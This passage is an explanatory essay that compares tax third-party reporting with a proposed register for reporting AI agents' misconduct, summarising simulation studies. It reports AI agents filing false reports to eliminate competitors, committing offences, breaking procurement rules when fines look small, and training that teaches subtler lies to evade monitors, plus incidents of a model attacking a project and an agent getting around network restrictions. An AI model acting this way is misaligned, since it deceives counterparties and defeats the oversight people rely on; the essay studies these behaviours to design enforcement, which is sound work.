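Employers also have a reason to record wages. A company that pays a clerk $60,000 can deduct that amount from its taxable profit, which saves it $12,600 at the US federal corporate rate of 21%. If it claimed the deduction but filed no W-2, its tax return would include wages that no form accounted for.

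The deduction doesn't always outweigh the gain from hiding wages. The Norwegian restaurants and hairdressers could, together with their workers, save as much as 20% of any wages they hid, even after losing the deduction. Value-added tax removes this joint gain, because the seller's tax and the buyer's deduction are the same amount.

### Opposite interests in value-added tax

Under a value-added tax (VAT), each firm in a supply chain pays tax on the difference between its sales and its purchases. To deduct a purchase, it needs a receipt from the supplier.

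Suppose a weaver who has no purchases of her own sells sheets to a shop for $1,000, and the shop sells them to households for $1,500. At Chile's rate of 19%, the weaver owes $190. The shop owes $285 on its sales but deducts the $190, so it pays $95.

| | Weaver pays | Shop pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare everything | $190 | $95 | $285 |
| Weaver hides her sale and gives no receipt | $0 | $285 | $285 |
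| Shop hides its sales too | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If only the weaver's sale goes unrecorded, she saves $190 and the shop pays $190 more. They gain nothing as a pair, so the shop will insist on a receipt. The householders can't deduct anything, so they have no reason to ask for one, and the shop can leave its sales to them off its books without their agreement. It may then prefer to hide its purchase from the weaver too, because recording much larger purchases than sales would look suspicious. Evasion can therefore spread from the last sale back up the chain.

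In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether the receipts deter evasion. In late 2008 and again in 2009, Chile's tax authority wrote to a total of about 102,000 randomly chosen firms to say that it had selected them for analysis and could audit them if anything looked irregular. About 306,600 firms got no letter. Over the next four months, the audit letters raised the median firm's VAT payment by 7.6%. Other letters, which appealed to social norms or described the authority's website, had no clear effect on the median.

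Pomeranz then looked at about 133,000 firms that sold both to consumers and to other firms. The letter made them 1.33 percentage points more likely to declare higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other firms, the increase was only 0.12 points and could easily be due to chance. An auditor can find a hidden sale more easily if the buyer has a receipt, so if firms had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the letter should have raised declared sales to other firms more. They had probably been hiding few of those sales to begin with. Firms might instead have read the letter as a warning specifically about consumer sales, but Pomeranz saw no sign of this when she tested its wording in interviews.

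Her second experiment involved 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that the authority suspected of evasion. The authority told half of them to expect an audit in a few months. Their suppliers became 4.28 percentage points more likely to pay more VAT than a year earlier, while the firms' customers hardly changed what they paid. The weaver's example predicts this, because a shop that expects an audit starts asking for receipts, so its supplier has to declare the sales. Because of delays and a large earthquake, the authority audited only 27% of the firms, and it learned who their trading partners were only from the audits, so the evidence covers only part of the group.

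These firms had been under the same VAT rules all along. Most Chilean firms kept their receipts in handwritten books, which the tax authority saw only during an audit, and the small firms probably expected that nobody would look at theirs. Two firms with opposite interests can both keep honest records, but only if they believe that someone may compare them.

### Paying shoppers to ask for receipts

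The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to fix the last link of the chain by giving shoppers a reason to want receipts. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi 2019) studies the programme, which began in October 2007. A shopper gives her taxpayer number at the till, and the shop sends the receipt to the tax authority. The government then shares 30% of the VAT that the shop itself paid that month among the customers who gave their numbers. This rebate averages about 1% of the price. Shoppers who enrol online also get a lottery ticket for every $50 they spend. They can check whether shops have sent in their receipts and complain if not.

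By the end of 2011, 13 million people had enrolled, and 135,102 of them had filed 1.15 million complaints. Retailers' declared revenue rose by at least 21% over four years relative to that of wholesalers, which sell mostly to other firms. Firms declared about 3% more revenue after the first complaint about them. Retailers also declared more expenses, but the state still collected 9.3% more tax after paying the rewards.

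The programme probably left a lot of evasion in place. São Paulo's finance secretary had said that retailers evaded tax on about 60% of their sales. If that was right, a 21% increase would raise declared sales from 40% of the true total to only about 48%.

The rewards could also have cost more than they brought in, because the state pays them even on sales that shops would have declared anyway. If it returned 30% of the tax on every sale, declared tax would have to rise by about 43% for the state to break even. Naritomi estimates that it rose by 25.9%, so the state must have paid out much less than 30%, presumably because many shoppers never claimed a reward.

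A shop could offer a discount to customers who go without a receipt, but it would have to match the government's reward and make a deal with each customer. It would also reveal its evasion to everyone it asked. In Naritomi's model, customers can expose a shop much as workers can expose a large employer. Suppose each customer has a 0.1% chance of informing the authority, and an audit without informers would find the evasion 30% of the time. With informers, the audit would find it about 37% of the time if the shop has 100 customers, and about 74% if it has 1,000. In line with this, the programme had larger effects in trades with many customers and small purchases.

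For at least six months after winning even $5 in the lottery, people asked for more receipts than those who had the same odds but didn't win. A shop can't easily match a lottery by offering a discount, so prizes may deter collusion better than their cash value suggests.

A register could reward the linen supplier for each order it reports, but the reward would be easier to defeat than the one in São Paulo. The hotel's agent could offer a slightly larger discount for not reporting. Because two agents can agree on a discount in seconds, the trouble of making many small deals would no longer protect the system. The lottery would probably also help less, unless a person at the supplier cared about winning.

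### What a supplier gains by reporting

The supplier's invoice already has some of the advantages of a wage record. The hotel wants to deduct what it spends on linen, so its accountant will ask for an invoice for Friday's 60 sets even if the agent left them out of its log. A register that used invoices could rely on the hotel's interest in claiming the deduction. It could also fine suppliers for each missing record, as the IRS does.

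Nobody has a similar reason to record what the agent said about a rival's $35 offer, because recording a lie doesn't earn anyone a deduction. The register could fine suppliers for failing to report suspicious remarks, but that would encourage needless reports like those banks already file. The register would usually have to rely on suppliers that choose to complain.

Some counterparties may report for the wrong reasons. If a complaint can get an agent banned from a marketplace, a supplier could file a false one against a competitor's sales agent. Employers are seldom tempted to do this, since a false W-2 wouldn't hurt a competitor.

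### False reports in three simulated markets

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when AI agents can report their competitors. They built three simulated markets, each with its own rules of conduct.

In the advertising market, each agent writes posts to promote a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favorites. In the chatbot market, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users pick the better answer. In the fishing market, the agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. The stock grows back, but if the agents take too many, it collapses and nobody can catch any more. The rules come from real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

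Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and an agent that was removed earned nothing afterwards. The agents saw a list of agents already banned, but not who had reported them.

Half of the agents in each market were bad. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt made them by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, in this case bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples involved advertising, chatbots, fishing or reports. The good agents received the same amount of training on sound advice and secure code. In three other versions, Ye and Steinhardt gave the bad agents instructions instead. In the mildest version, they told the agents to win at all costs. In the next, they hinted that the agents could use the reporting system to eliminate competitors, and in the last, they told them to do it.

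At first, any report was enough to remove an agent. In the advertising and chatbot markets, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. Some of the bad agents explained why in their written reasoning. One planned to report an apparent competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition," a kind of reason that no good agent wrote down.

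In the fishing market, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. An advertiser gains when any competitor disappears, even one that followed the rules, but a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish, since they threaten everyone's catch. The agents seem to have reported honestly where it served their interests, much as a shop asks the weaver for a receipt because it benefits from having one.

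However, this result depended on how the agents had come to misbehave. When Ye and Steinhardt told agents to win at all costs, the agents filed many false reports in the fishing market too, and removed most participants within three rounds. So a shared interest in honest reports doesn't help if an agent attacks its competitors indiscriminately.

The tests also show how hard it can be to get honest agents to report. In early trials of the chatbot market, agents concentrated on their answers, and good agents overlooked obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt therefore added a reminder for agents to consider their ranking and whether their last opponent deserved a report. All agents got this reminder, and it may have encouraged false reports as well as accurate ones.

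Ye and Steinhardt used Qwen3-Next for the main tests and found a similar pattern with GPT-OSS-120B, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. In the advertising market, increasing the harmful training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 led to more false reports, but adding competitors didn't.

### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. In four of them, a small language model checks whether the reported agent broke the rules.

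| Rule | When it removes the reported agent | What a false report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Always | Nothing |
| Checked | If the check confirms the report | Nothing |
| Backfire | If the check confirms the report | Removal |
| RepVote | If enough reliable reports trigger a check, and it confirms them | A lower reliability score |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | A score that falls faster with each false report |

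Under the Checked rule, a liar can try again every round, and each attempt requires another check. The Backfire rule prevents these repeated attempts, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake. The last two rules keep false reporters in the market but give their reports less weight.

In RepVote, a reporter with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has the reliability score

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

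A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. Reports against an agent trigger a check once the reporters' scores add up to at least 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough.

RepVote has a weakness that resembles money laundering. An agent that files two accurate reports for every false one can keep its score around 0.67 forever. EscRepVote counts the first false report k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times and so on, which gives

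(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set k to 3. Suppose an agent has filed no accurate reports.

| False reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

After three false reports, the agent's score under EscRepVote is 2 / (3 + 3 × 6), or about 0.10. The agent would have to report the same competitor in seven different rounds to trigger a check without other agents' reports, compared with two rounds under RepVote. It would need 36 accurate reports to bring its score back to 0.67, compared with six under RepVote.

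The difference grows with time. An agent that files 300 reports and never lets its score drop below 0.67 can include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote.

The escalating rule may be too harsh on honest reporters that file a lot. Suppose 5% of a supplier's reports are honest mistakes. After 100 reports its score is 0.68, but after 1,000 it is only 0.20, even though the supplier is just as accurate as before. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations were too short to show much of this effect. A register that ran for years could let old mistakes expire.

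### Which rule worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested the five rules in 12 settings, one for each kind of bad agent in each market. They scored each rule by how well it removed agents that had misbehaved while keeping those that hadn't. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings in which it came first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
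| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 | 6 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 | 4 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 | 11 |

EscRepVote was the most dependable, though it never had the highest peak. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and missed second place by 0.01 in the other. In eight settings, it also needed less checking than Checked because reports from known liars rarely triggered a check.

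Backfire did best against agents that had instructions or hints to abuse the reporting system, with some of the highest scores in the comparison. Those agents filed so many false reports that it soon removed them. It did worst against the fine-tuned agents in the chatbot market, where its score was the lowest in the comparison and worse than chance. Good agents made mistakes, as did the small model that checked their reports, and either kind of error could get an honest reporter removed. A marketplace that doesn't know what kind of dishonest agents it will face would be safer with EscRepVote.

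The exact rankings are less certain. Each score is an average of eight runs. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in one setting with k at 3, but it scored 3.40 in the same setting with the same k when Ye and Steinhardt later tested different values of k with four runs each. Many of the gaps between rules are smaller than that difference. The broad result is more convincing, because EscRepVote did well in all three markets.

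A language model also judged which agents had actually broken the rules. Its judgments matched a more capable model's for 81% to 89% of the agents. Its errors were mostly missed violations, so some reports counted as false may have been accurate. But missed violations are unlikely to explain away the false reports, given what the bad agents wrote about their motives.

The simulations leave out several difficulties a real register would face. Every agent was either good or bad, whereas a real supplier might report honestly most of the time and lie about one important rival. None of the agents tried to fool the model that checked the reports, and none could come back under a new name. On a real register, an agent whose score had fallen to 0.10 could register again and start at 0.67, unless the score was attached to its operator.

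The biggest difficulty in the linen sale is that the check works only if it can establish whether a report is true. In the simulations, the checking model could read the posts, answers or catches that an agent was accused of. But if the supplier rightly complained that the $35 offer was invented, a model that read the agent's messages would find nothing wrong. Three such complaints could cut an honest supplier's score to 0.10. The register should therefore lower a supplier's score only when the check shows that a report is false, not whenever the check fails to confirm it. That would protect honest suppliers, but it would also let dishonest ones make uncheckable accusations without penalty.

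### Paying reporters who agree

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005. It pays each reporter according to how well her report predicts what another reporter says.

Suppose two suppliers have both negotiated with the hotel's agent, and the register asks each whether she noticed a problem. Suppose also that 30% of agents cheat, and that a supplier notices a problem with 80% of cheating agents and, by mistake, with 10% of honest ones. The chance that one supplier noticed a problem is then about 64% if the other did and about 16% if the other didn't.

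The register turns her answer into a prediction, q, which is 0.64 if she reports a problem and 0.16 if she doesn't. It then looks at the other supplier's answer, x, which is 1 for a problem and 0 for none, and pays her

$10 × (1 − (x − q)²)

If the other supplier is honest, she can expect the following.

| What she noticed | Payment if she reports a problem | Payment if she reports none |
|---|---|---|
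| A problem | $7.70 | $5.39 |
| No problem | $6.34 | $8.65 |

Honesty pays $2.31 more in both cases, and the register never has to find out whether the agent cheated.

But the suppliers can earn more if neither is honest. Each earns $8.36 on average when both tell the truth and $9.74 when both always report no problem. Even when both always report a problem, each earns $8.72, and the hotel's agent takes the blame. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI to develop economic theory, mentions this as a known weakness of the method.

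*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which paid online volunteers played a very simple version of the game and soon coordinated on false answers that paid more. Volunteers with no financial reason to be truthful gave more honest answers. Copies of one model might coordinate even more easily than people.

The method also needs the suppliers' experiences to be related. If the agent lies to one supplier in ten, one supplier's experience may reveal little about another's. *Theorist Toolbox* explains that when experiences are unrelated, a reporter does at least as well by always giving the same answer as by reporting truthfully. Many dealings, including the linen sale, have only one counterparty anyway.

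The guarantee of honesty also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, for example that 30% of agents cheat. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

Some newer schemes can be run without knowing these beliefs, but they need more reports. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies schemes that pay two reporters according to how much their answers reveal about each other. If the number of pairs of answers is fixed at three or fewer, no such scheme can give an unbiased reward, except one that always pays nothing. With four or five pairs of yes-or-no answers, essentially one scheme works. If the number of pairs varies at random, fewer than three can be enough on average. Two suppliers could provide enough pairs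 if they deal with the same agents every week, but not if they have met only one agent once.

Reporters may also have a stake in the outcome. If a supplier would gain $500 from a competitor's removal, the extra $2.31 for honesty won't stop her from lying. The payments would have to be more than 200 times larger. *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives* works out when such a scheme can still produce honest answers from people who care about the result. But where a false report is very profitable, the reward for honesty could cost more than an investigation.

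Checking a few reports against the truth may work better than comparing them all with each other, as peer prediction does. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares the two approaches when reporters can choose what to base their answers on. Suppliers might, for instance, all judge an agent by whether its messages were polite, because that takes little effort and makes it easy to agree. Peer prediction then has to be combined with occasional checks, and the paper proves that it needs more of them than a simple scheme that pays only for answers that pass a check. It needs more because the checks must also outweigh the reward a supplier gets for giving the same easy answer as everyone else.

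Spot checks suit routine records better than accusations. A register could compare 5% of reported orders with bank payments and fine suppliers for errors they should have avoided. But if it acted on accusations and checked only 5% of them, deterring a supplier that stood to gain $500 from a false one would require a potential loss of at least $9,500. Checking every accusation before removing anyone would be cheaper.

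## Proof, sanctions and prevention after a report

Even a truthful report achieves nothing until somebody acts on it. When a W-2 and a tax return disagree, the IRS can usually resolve the mismatch by mail. A similar procedure could work for missing orders in a register for AI agents, but not for most other kinds of misbehavior.

### From a mismatch to a tax bill

Suppose the clerk earns $60,000 and declares $50,000. The IRS first has to gather and compare the returns and the payers' forms, which it warns can take eight months or more. If an examiner confirms the gap, the clerk gets a CP2000 notice and has 30 days to reply, or 60 if she lives abroad. She can accept the correction and pay the missing tax, with interest from the original due date and possibly a penalty. If she disagrees, she can send a signed explanation with documents, and if the hospital made the mistake, she can ask it to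 correct its records.

The IRS sends her a statutory notice of deficiency if she doesn't reply or if it rejects her explanation. She then has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, and the IRS can't extend the deadline. If she misses it, the IRS assumes its figures are right and bills her. IRS staff call this a default, a term explained in *4.8.9 Statutory Notices of Deficiency*, part of the agency's manual.

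Filing no return wouldn't help her either, because the IRS can prepare one from third parties' reports. According to its data book, the IRS closed 592,773 such cases in fiscal year 2025 and assessed almost $2.9 billion.

The procedure takes little work because the hospital has already supplied the evidence, a figure filed with the clerk's name and Social Security number. She has to explain the difference, and if she doesn't respond, the IRS can bill her without going to court. Even so, the agency doesn't pursue most mismatches. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, reported in 2015 that matching flagged more than 20 million individual returns a year. If that number is still about right, the 987,460 cases closed in 2025 were roughly one in twenty of those flagged.

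### When the operator disputes the report

A register could handle Friday's linen order in much the same way. If the hotel denied placing the order, a delivery receipt or bank payment would probably settle the question. If it ignored the notice, the register could reasonably accept the supplier's record.

The invented $35 offer would take much more work to prove. An investigator would have to establish that the agent sent the message, that no rival had made the offer, and that the agent wasn't repeating someone else's mistake. The supplier cut its price by $5 on each of 400 sets, so it might claim $2,000, but the hotel could answer that the supplier would have cut the price anyway.

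A digital signature would prove only who sent the message. Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit on oracles, systems that fetch outside data for blockchain programs. An oracle can show that a report of rain came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

The tax rule about silence would also be dangerous here, because a competitor that filed a false accusation would win whenever the accused operator missed a letter. A register should therefore apply the rule only to routine records backed by a payment or delivery, and investigate accusations even when nobody answers them.

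### Four studies of a simulated town

In four studies released in November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when AI agents can report each other and a report can lead to punishment. They built a town of ten agents, modelled on an earlier simulation called Emergence World. Every game hour, each agent took a turn, with 39 tools for moving, talking, working, voting and other actions. Four of the tools were offences: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

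The studies consisted of 79 main runs, each lasting two or three game days. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, because Grok agents had been especially violent in Emergence World. Two of the three researchers designed the system of signed records that the studies tested, and all three designed the rules that run on it. They limited this conflict of interest by registering their hypotheses in advance, reporting every run and publishing their code and data.

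In the first study, signing every action made no clear difference to the number of offences when nobody used the signatures. Runs averaged 12.3 offences without signatures and 8.7 with them, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33.

In the second study, agents could report an offence only by walking to a police station, and few did. The offender lost points if the report was proven. Agents reported 16% of offences when proof depended on witnesses and 4% when the signed record supplied it. There were 267 offences across the five runs of the witness version and 260 across the five runs of the signed-record version, more than the 191 in the version without enforcement.

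The third study removed the walk and let agents report from anywhere.

| Five runs of each version | Witnesses | Signed records |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proved | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Offences by the worst offender | 126 | 107 |
| Offences by the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Offences against agents that had reported | 15 | 17 |

Agents now filed about one report for every three offences. The signed record proved all but three of the reports, and those three matched no offence. The software simulated witnesses by accepting each correct report with a probability taken from Australian police statistics.

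It is less certain that signed records reduced offending. Agents committed fewer offences with signed records in four of the five pairs of runs, but the runs varied a lot, and the researchers did no significance tests. They also told the agents with signed records that a reported crime "is always proven" and the other agents only that it might be, so the announcement may have mattered more than the records did.

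The worst offender was an agent called Anchor, whose instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict". It received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the third study and usually offended again within about an hour of game time. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a drawback.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the drop in offences to the other nine agents, but their counts don't fully support this. With signed records, Anchor committed 19 fewer offences and the other nine together committed 17 fewer. The others' offences fell by 61% and Anchor's by only 15%, so the others may have responded more strongly, but ten runs are too few to show this reliably.

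### Why offending still paid

The researchers also worked out whether an agent had anything to fear. An act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that affected its pay, and a proven report cost it 210. With 33% of offences reported, the expected penalty was

- with signed records: 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69
- with witnesses: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

The 0.486 is the Australian rate of proof for intimidation. The gain from offending exceeded the expected penalty in both versions, though only narrowly with signed records. For the penalty to cancel the gain, victims and witnesses would have had to report 38% of offences with signed records (80 / 210), or 78% when proof relied on witnesses. Better proof therefore removed most of the net gain from offending, and removing the rest would have required more reports.

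The agents may not have been making this calculation. When the researchers removed the benefits of Influence in the second study, offences fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

### Retaliation against reporters

In the third study, offenders committed 32 offences against agents that had reported them. In the second, they committed 61, including 25 in a single run. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe this as retribution. Some of it may have been coincidence, because Anchor attacked so often that it would have hit some reporters anyway. A better test would compare how often it attacked the same agents before and after they reported it.

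A linen supplier has more ordinary reasons to worry. A hotel that resents a complaint can simply buy its linen elsewhere.

Tax reporting avoids most of this problem because the hospital files a W-2 for everyone it employs, so the clerk has no reason to take hers personally. Routine records would protect suppliers in the same way. When a supplier makes an accusation, the register could hide the supplier's name at first. The hotel might still guess the name from the details, and if the case went further, it would need to know the evidence against it to defend itself.

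### Who should run the register

In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations. One, which included Anchor, ran the town. It blocked offences, kept the only log and judged every report. As long as this organisation was honest, no agent committed an offence.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit offences, deleted the evidence and, every four game hours, filed a false report against another organisation's agent. Anchor committed 71 offences over five runs, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints it received and all 55 of its own false reports.

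In the alternative system, each organisation checked every record itself. An action went ahead only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's confirmed it. The same host tried the same tricks, but no offences occurred and none of the 55 false reports succeeded.

The researchers acknowledge that this result follows almost automatically from the rules. The agents' response was harder to predict. Agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although the host had upheld none. None of these agents tried to have the cheating organisation's agents removed. People would have to watch for a dishonest host themselves.

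Requiring everyone to agree protects the innocent but also gives each organisation a veto. A dishonest organisation could block a true report about an ally, or block a competitor's legitimate action. The study didn't test for such abuse of the veto, or for what happens when two organisations cheat together. Every organisation also holds a copy of every record, so linen suppliers could see what the others charge and might find it easier to keep prices high.

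A tax authority is a central host too. People can accept its role partly because it doesn't compete with them, and because the clerk can take a dispute to an independent court. The hospital and the clerk also keep their own copies of the W-2, so the IRS couldn't change it without their noticing. A similar arrangement seems best for a register of agents' dealings. An independent body that runs no trading agents would hold records that both sides have signed and kept copies of, and the parties could appeal its decisions. A marketplace with its own agents could collect records, but it shouldn't judge complaints about those agents.

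### Can a penalty change what an agent does?

Tax enforcement has most of its effect on people who never receive a notice. They declare their income correctly because they expect to be caught if they don't. Matching led to $5.9 billion in assessments in fiscal year 2025, equal to about 0.1% of the $5.3 trillion that the IRS collected.

Audits also lead people to pay more tax in later years. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues used random audits to measure this effect and found that the later increase in payments was worth at least three times what the audit itself brought in. The increase lasts for at least 14 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary of the study.

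An agent might not carry a lesson forward in this way. The session that placed Friday's order may have ended before a notice arrives, and the next session may have no record of it. Even when an agent has a record of a penalty, the penalty may not deter it.

In a public goods game, players decide how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. People tend to contribute more when they can pay to punish those who give little, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports no such increase among AI agents, whatever the model's size. Some agents punished the players who had contributed most.

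Penalties worked much better in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which pairs of AI-run companies decided how much of several goods to produce. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban made no reliable difference. When a program monitored the market and applied penalties from a public list, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The program acted without needing a complaint, and its penalties reduced the profit that the agents were trying to earn, whereas Anchor's penalties took away points that its instructions hadn't told it to value.

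In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) report the experiment closest to the case of the hotel's purchasing agent. They told twelve models to buy toner for a company that wanted to save money. An environmental rule required a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule without mentioning a fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. When the fine was large and an audit was likely, it again obeyed every time.

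Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a small chance of a $2,400 fine wasn't enough to deter a model that weighed the expected fine against the saving. Five of the twelve models obeyed as often with the small fine as without it, while Gemma 4's rate of obedience fell from 100% without the fine to 48% with it. When the rule was worded more softly and the fine stayed the same, Grok 4.1 Fast obeyed 8% of the time, but this rose to 92% when it was also told that another company had been fined.

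In this experiment, the company would have paid the fine, and the agents weighed the cost on its behalf. A penalty for the operator can therefore influence an agent if the penalty is large enough and the agent knows about it. A register might do more good by publicising its fines than by setting small ones.

### Fining the operator

The tax evidence applies most directly to operators, because they are people and firms with money to lose. A hotel that expects a fine can give its agent a lower spending limit, check the agent's orders or switch to another model.

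The choice of model could matter a lot. In the toner experiment, compliance across different wordings and fines ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model. Stricter instructions also helped some models much more than others. When staff pressed the agents to break the rule, an order to follow the law regardless of what users asked raised Grok's compliance by 76 percentage points on average, but GLM 4.7 Flash's by only 7. An urgent deadline still led several models to break the rule every time. None of the twelve models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. An operator would still have to test its own agent to know which remedy works.

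The main legal difficulty is that operators can't foresee everything their agents do. Hadfield and Koh point out that few laws hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or prevent, and that employers and other principals are usually liable only for what their agents had actual or apparent authority to do. An instruction as general as "make $1 million" leaves the limits of that authority unclear.

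Reports could reduce this difficulty. The hotel might not have foreseen the first hidden order, but after a notice from the register about it, the hotel can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a second. A court could treat the notice as a warning and hold the hotel responsible if it changed nothing.

Hadfield and Koh also consider making agents legal persons, with assets that a court could seize. The victim could then get compensation without proving that the operator was at fault. But losing the assets might affect the agent no more than losing Influence affected Anchor, and an operator could give its agent too little money to cover the harm.

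### Retraining the model

Unlike a tax authority, a developer can change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Anthropic's replays of the incident in which a Claude model attacked a software project during the British government's tests. The original model began the attack in 83% of replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%.

Retraining can also teach a model to hide its misconduct. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when this happens. Suppose a developer trains purchasing agents in a simulated market, and a hotel wants a price that no supplier will accept unless the agent lies. An agent that gets the price earns a reward of 1. An obvious lie takes effort equivalent to 0.05 in reward, and a monitor catches 90% of such lies. A subtler lie takes effort equivalent to 0.10, and the monitor catches 20% of these.

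| What the agent does | No penalty | No reward if caught | No reward for any lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious lie | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Subtle lie | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, training favours the obvious lie. If the developer withholds the reward only when the monitor catches a lie, training favours the subtle one. The monitor then flags fewer lies, so the developer may think the problem has gone away. Giving up would be the better choice only if the monitor caught more than 90% of subtle lies.

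Removing the reward for every lie avoids this problem, but the developer has to know about the lies that the monitor misses. The developer could know about them in a simulated market, because it sets every rival's price. Hochberg's other suggestion is to reward an agent for admitting that a task can't be done. In his simulations, this worked much better when the reward was in place before the penalty.

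OpenAI already tries not to train its models to evade its misalignment monitors. Hochberg notes that when these monitors flag something during training, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged. It also paused training after the July incident, and again after an agent got around its network restrictions on September 20. These decisions were voluntary, and outsiders can't easily check whether a fix worked. Hochberg therefore proposes that developers tell an independent body what went wrong, what they changed, and whether a monitor that played no part in training confirmed the improvement. A register could supply some of that confirmation from suppliers' reports.

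### Withdrawing the agent

Switching an agent off stops it whether or not penalties would deter it. Anchor committed 86% of the offences in the third study, so removing it at the start could have prevented most of them, unless other agents had taken its place.

Operators can shut down their own agents, and a company that hosts a model can stop serving a customer. If the hotel runs a downloaded model on its own machines and won't switch it off, suppliers can only refuse to deal with it. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised computing could produce agents that nobody can stop.

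Deciding how much to withdraw is also hard. Banning one session achieves little if the hotel can start another, but banning a model because it lied for one hotel could disrupt thousands of honest businesses. The register would need evidence from many operators before blaming the model.

Hadfield and Koh question whether an agent that breaks a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever, and cite research in which erasing old records sometimes helps sustain cooperation. A temporary suspension or a lower spending limit would often be enough, and would do less damage than a permanent ban if the report turned out to be false.

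### Stopping the action instead

Americans misreport 6% of income when third parties report it without withholding tax, but 1% when employers also withhold tax. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to withholding is a check that blocks or delays an action before it takes effect.

Such a check worked in the simulated town. When the rules blocked all four offences, the agents in the first two studies made 124 attempts and none succeeded. Anchor made 109 of those attempts, and the check stopped them without having to change Anchor's goals.

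In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) found that preventing misconduct also worked better than punishing it in a simulated market of 18 trading agents. Each agent made one of three goods and needed the other two, and it could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. The best of eight arrangements let agents hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which could make sure both sides delivered. It did better than letting agents pay to punish cheats or take complaints to a court. The researchers then wrote six sets of instructions for hostile agents, and the most damaging set cut honest agents' gains by 13.3%.

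A payment card with a $15,000 limit would work for the hotel's linen purchases. Thursday's order used $14,400 of the limit, so the card would have declined Friday's $2,160 order, and the supplier wouldn't have needed to report anything. The limit would also work if the agent went to a different supplier on Friday, as long as it had no other way to pay.

Wrongly refusing an order is harder to correct than withholding too much tax. If the hospital withholds too much, the clerk gets the money back, which is part of the reason the IRS paid $638.8 billion in refunds in fiscal year 2025. But if a check wrongly refuses a hotel's order and the hotel has no clean sheets on Saturday, a refund can't fix that.

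Suppose p is the chance that an action is misconduct, H is the harm it would do that nobody could repair later, and C is the cost of refusing it if it is honest. Refusing is better than allowing the action and relying on reports if

pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the agent tries to send $50,000 to an unknown account and refusing an honest payment would cost $200, refusal makes sense once the chance of misconduct passes 0.4%. A wrong linen order does less damage because the hotel can return the sheets. If return postage costs $100 and wrongly refusing an order costs $500, refusal makes sense only if misconduct is at least 83% likely.

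Delaying a deal is often a better compromise than refusing it. If the supplier waits an hour for someone at the hotel to confirm the order, and the wait costs $5, the threshold falls from 83% to about 5%. Holding the payment until the linen arrives would protect the hotel from a supplier that doesn't deliver. Both measures are closer to withholding than a refusal is, because an honest deal still goes ahead.

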